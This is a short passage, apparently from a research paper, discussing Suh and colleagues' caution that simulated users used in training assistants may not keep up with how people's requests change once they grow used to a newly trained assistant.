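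Suh and colleagues likewise warn that a simulated user has to remain realistic as the assistant changes during training. Their realistic user learned from people's conversations with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The new user in their table learned from conversations with different assistants in a different period, and the assistant trained with the realistic user did just as well with it. But neither simulated user learned from conversations with the newly trained assistant, so both could miss any change in how people ask for things once they get used to that assistant.
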